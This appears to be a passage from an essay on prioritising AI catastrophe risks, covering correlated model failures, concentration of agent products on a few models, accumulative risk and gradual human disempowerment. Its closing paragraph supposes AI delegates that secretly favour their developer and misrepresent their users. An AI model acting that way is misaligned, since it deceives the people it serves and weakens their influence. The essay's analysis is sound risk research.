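In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better guide to models' independence than the name of the company that made them. They collected answers from 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them, as a computer shrinks a file. Answers that compress well together share patterns of writing, even when their meanings differ. They then checked how often each pair of models made the same mistakes on ten other sets of tests.

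A score of 0 means that two models share no more mistakes than chance would predict. The pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 on average, and the pairs with the most different patterns scored 0.086, which is 48% lower. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not help, since the corresponding scores were nearly equal, at 0.141 and 0.139. A company that picks two models because they seem to say different things may therefore do little to reduce the mistakes they share.

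If *s* fell in proportion, replacing very similar models with very different ones would cut it from 5% to 2.6%, nearly as much as the general-model project does. This reading is optimistic because Tieman and Markou compared existing models and did not test whether replacing one makes a real system safer. Mistakes on test questions may also be a poor guide to catastrophes, and even the most varied pairs shared more mistakes than chance would predict.

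Programmers have long tried to make software more reliable by having several versions of a program vote. Suppose five programs each give a wrong result 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve language models and 224 programming problems, in which voting among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement expected from independent errors. With so little improvement, the majority of our five programs would still be wrong more than 5% of the time.

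The overlap is even stronger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three models' forecasts reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts, compared with about 2.1 for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

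This suggests that people can be a valuable check on AI if they don't copy its answers. The same paper found no clear sign that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, had picked up the models' biases after ChatGPT appeared, but the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. A busy clerk who approves an AI system's recommendations all day may be a much weaker check.

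### How few general models products depend on

Shared errors matter more if most products run on a few general models. Drexler accepted in 2023 that one general technology was providing many services, and its supply has become concentrated. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Almost all of them relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The main exceptions came from Chinese developers with their own models. Only nine of the 30 explicitly let customers choose between companies' models.

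*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found a similar pattern inside businesses. In 17 of its 20 case studies, the agents ran on closed models, which only their developers can inspect or change. In a broader survey for the same paper, 59% of deployed agents used more than one model, mostly for practical reasons such as sending easy tasks to a cheaper model or adding a separate one for speech. Using several models gives little protection against a shared flaw when each does a different part of the job, because none of them checks the others.

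These figures probably overstate concentration across all AI services, because Staufer and colleagues left out agents built for a single field and neither survey covers specialised systems such as the programs that set petrol prices. But products can share more than a model. Twenty of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to software tools, so a weakness in widely used software for that standard could also become a shared cause.

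Concentration makes *s* larger, but it may also make *s* easier to reduce. Staufer and colleagues point out that evaluators can focus on a handful of models. An improvement to three families of models could reach most of the agents in the index. Evaluators would still have to test the finished products, because an agent's tools and instructions can create dangers that its underlying model doesn't have. Only four of the 30 agents had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

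Improvements may also be slow to reach users. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes teams that kept old models running because a newer one would have broken their agents. A general-model project could therefore halve the risk from new models without making products that still use the old ones any safer.

An *s* of zero is hard to defend, since many products depend on the same few models and different models often fail together. But the evidence doesn't show whether *s* is above 2%, the point at which the general-model project overtakes monitoring in the example. Most of the shared errors in these studies are wrong answers to exam questions, and nobody knows what fraction of such flaws could cause a catastrophe.

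### When small harms add up

The calculation assumes that a catastrophe is a single event that either happens or doesn't. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which AI causes many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, lost jobs and intrusive surveillance. Each harm weakens the institutions that would help society recover from the next, until a shock that society could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

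A different calculation shows how this could change the ranking. Suppose each of ten domains has a 20% chance of a serious disruption during the decade, and that society can cope with up to three disruptions but collapses if there are four or more. The original formula would put the total risk at zero, because no disruption is a catastrophe by itself. If the disruptions are independent, the chance of collapse is 12.1%.

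| Project | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| None | 12.1% |
| Halve the chance of disruption in one domain | 10.3% |
| Cut the chance of disruption by a tenth in every domain | 8.8% |
| Make society resilient enough to cope with four disruptions | 3.3% |

These numbers are invented too, and nobody knows what it would cost to make society that much more resilient. But they show why resilience is a stronger priority on Kasirzadeh's view. Backup systems, trusted sources of information and financial reserves are useful no matter which disruptions occur. The table may understate their value, because on her account each disruption also leaves society less able to cope with the next.

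### Losing influence without any accident

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that even the second calculation would miss, because it requires no accident or attack. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to care what people want.

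Competition would drive the change. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. People as a whole could lose control over their future even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. In that case, *s* and all ten domain risks in the first calculation could be zero. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems is not enough, and they believe the process could eventually lead to human extinction.

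They also reject the assumption that domains are independent. Suppose AI takes over most jobs and the government supports everyone by taxing AI companies. This solves the immediate economic problem, but citizens now depend on the government for their income, while the government no longer depends on their work. If it later becomes oppressive, they can't pressure it by striking. So a project that lowers the risk in one domain can raise it in another, which the formula doesn't allow for.

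### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both underestimate resistance, because they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who lose jobs or influence may organise, vote for restrictions or refuse to use AI.

The history of algorithmic pricing partly supports him. Renters began suing RealPage within months of a journalistic investigation, and several states later changed their laws. But those renters could use independent courts and elect legislators who wanted their votes. Kulveit and colleagues expect these means of resistance to weaken as governments depend less on their citizens and use AI to predict and prevent unrest.

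They also considered whether one part of society would correct another, so Jedlička's description of their argument is a little unfair. They answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But the tobacco example also supports Jedlička, because many governments eventually restricted smoking. Neither paper measures whether resistance would be strong enough or come soon enough.

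Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. If he is right, a smooth decline in human influence is less likely and political upheaval is more likely, but resilience would still be valuable.

### The work that gradual risks favour

Kulveit and colleagues call for a different kind of monitoring, which measures how much influence people still have. Statisticians could track the share of national income that goes to AI systems, or the share of large companies' major decisions that AI makes. Researchers could also study how much popular culture people still create and whether citizens can understand new laws. These measures would show a gradual loss of influence that would not appear in incident reports, because no particular system has failed.

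They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI ownership of assets, and taxing income from AI. They expect these measures mainly to provide more time. The more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to avoid it, and a country that acts alone may fall behind others. International agreements would therefore make national rules more effective.

For the longer term, they recommend strengthening people's influence directly, for example through faster and more representative democratic procedures, and fundamental research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests. They admit that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, so donors have no proven solution to fund. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise places much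 of the necessary work outside AI development, emphasising the need to manage how society adopts AI and to ensure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

The gradual view therefore favours governance, resilience and societal monitoring over most single-domain projects. But general models still need to be aligned. Kulveit and colleagues propose, for example, giving people AI delegates to represent their interests in decisions too fast or complicated for them to follow. A delegate that misunderstood its user or secretly favoured its developer would reduce the user's influence. If millions of delegates ran on the same general model, one flaw in it could lead them all to misrepresent their users at once.
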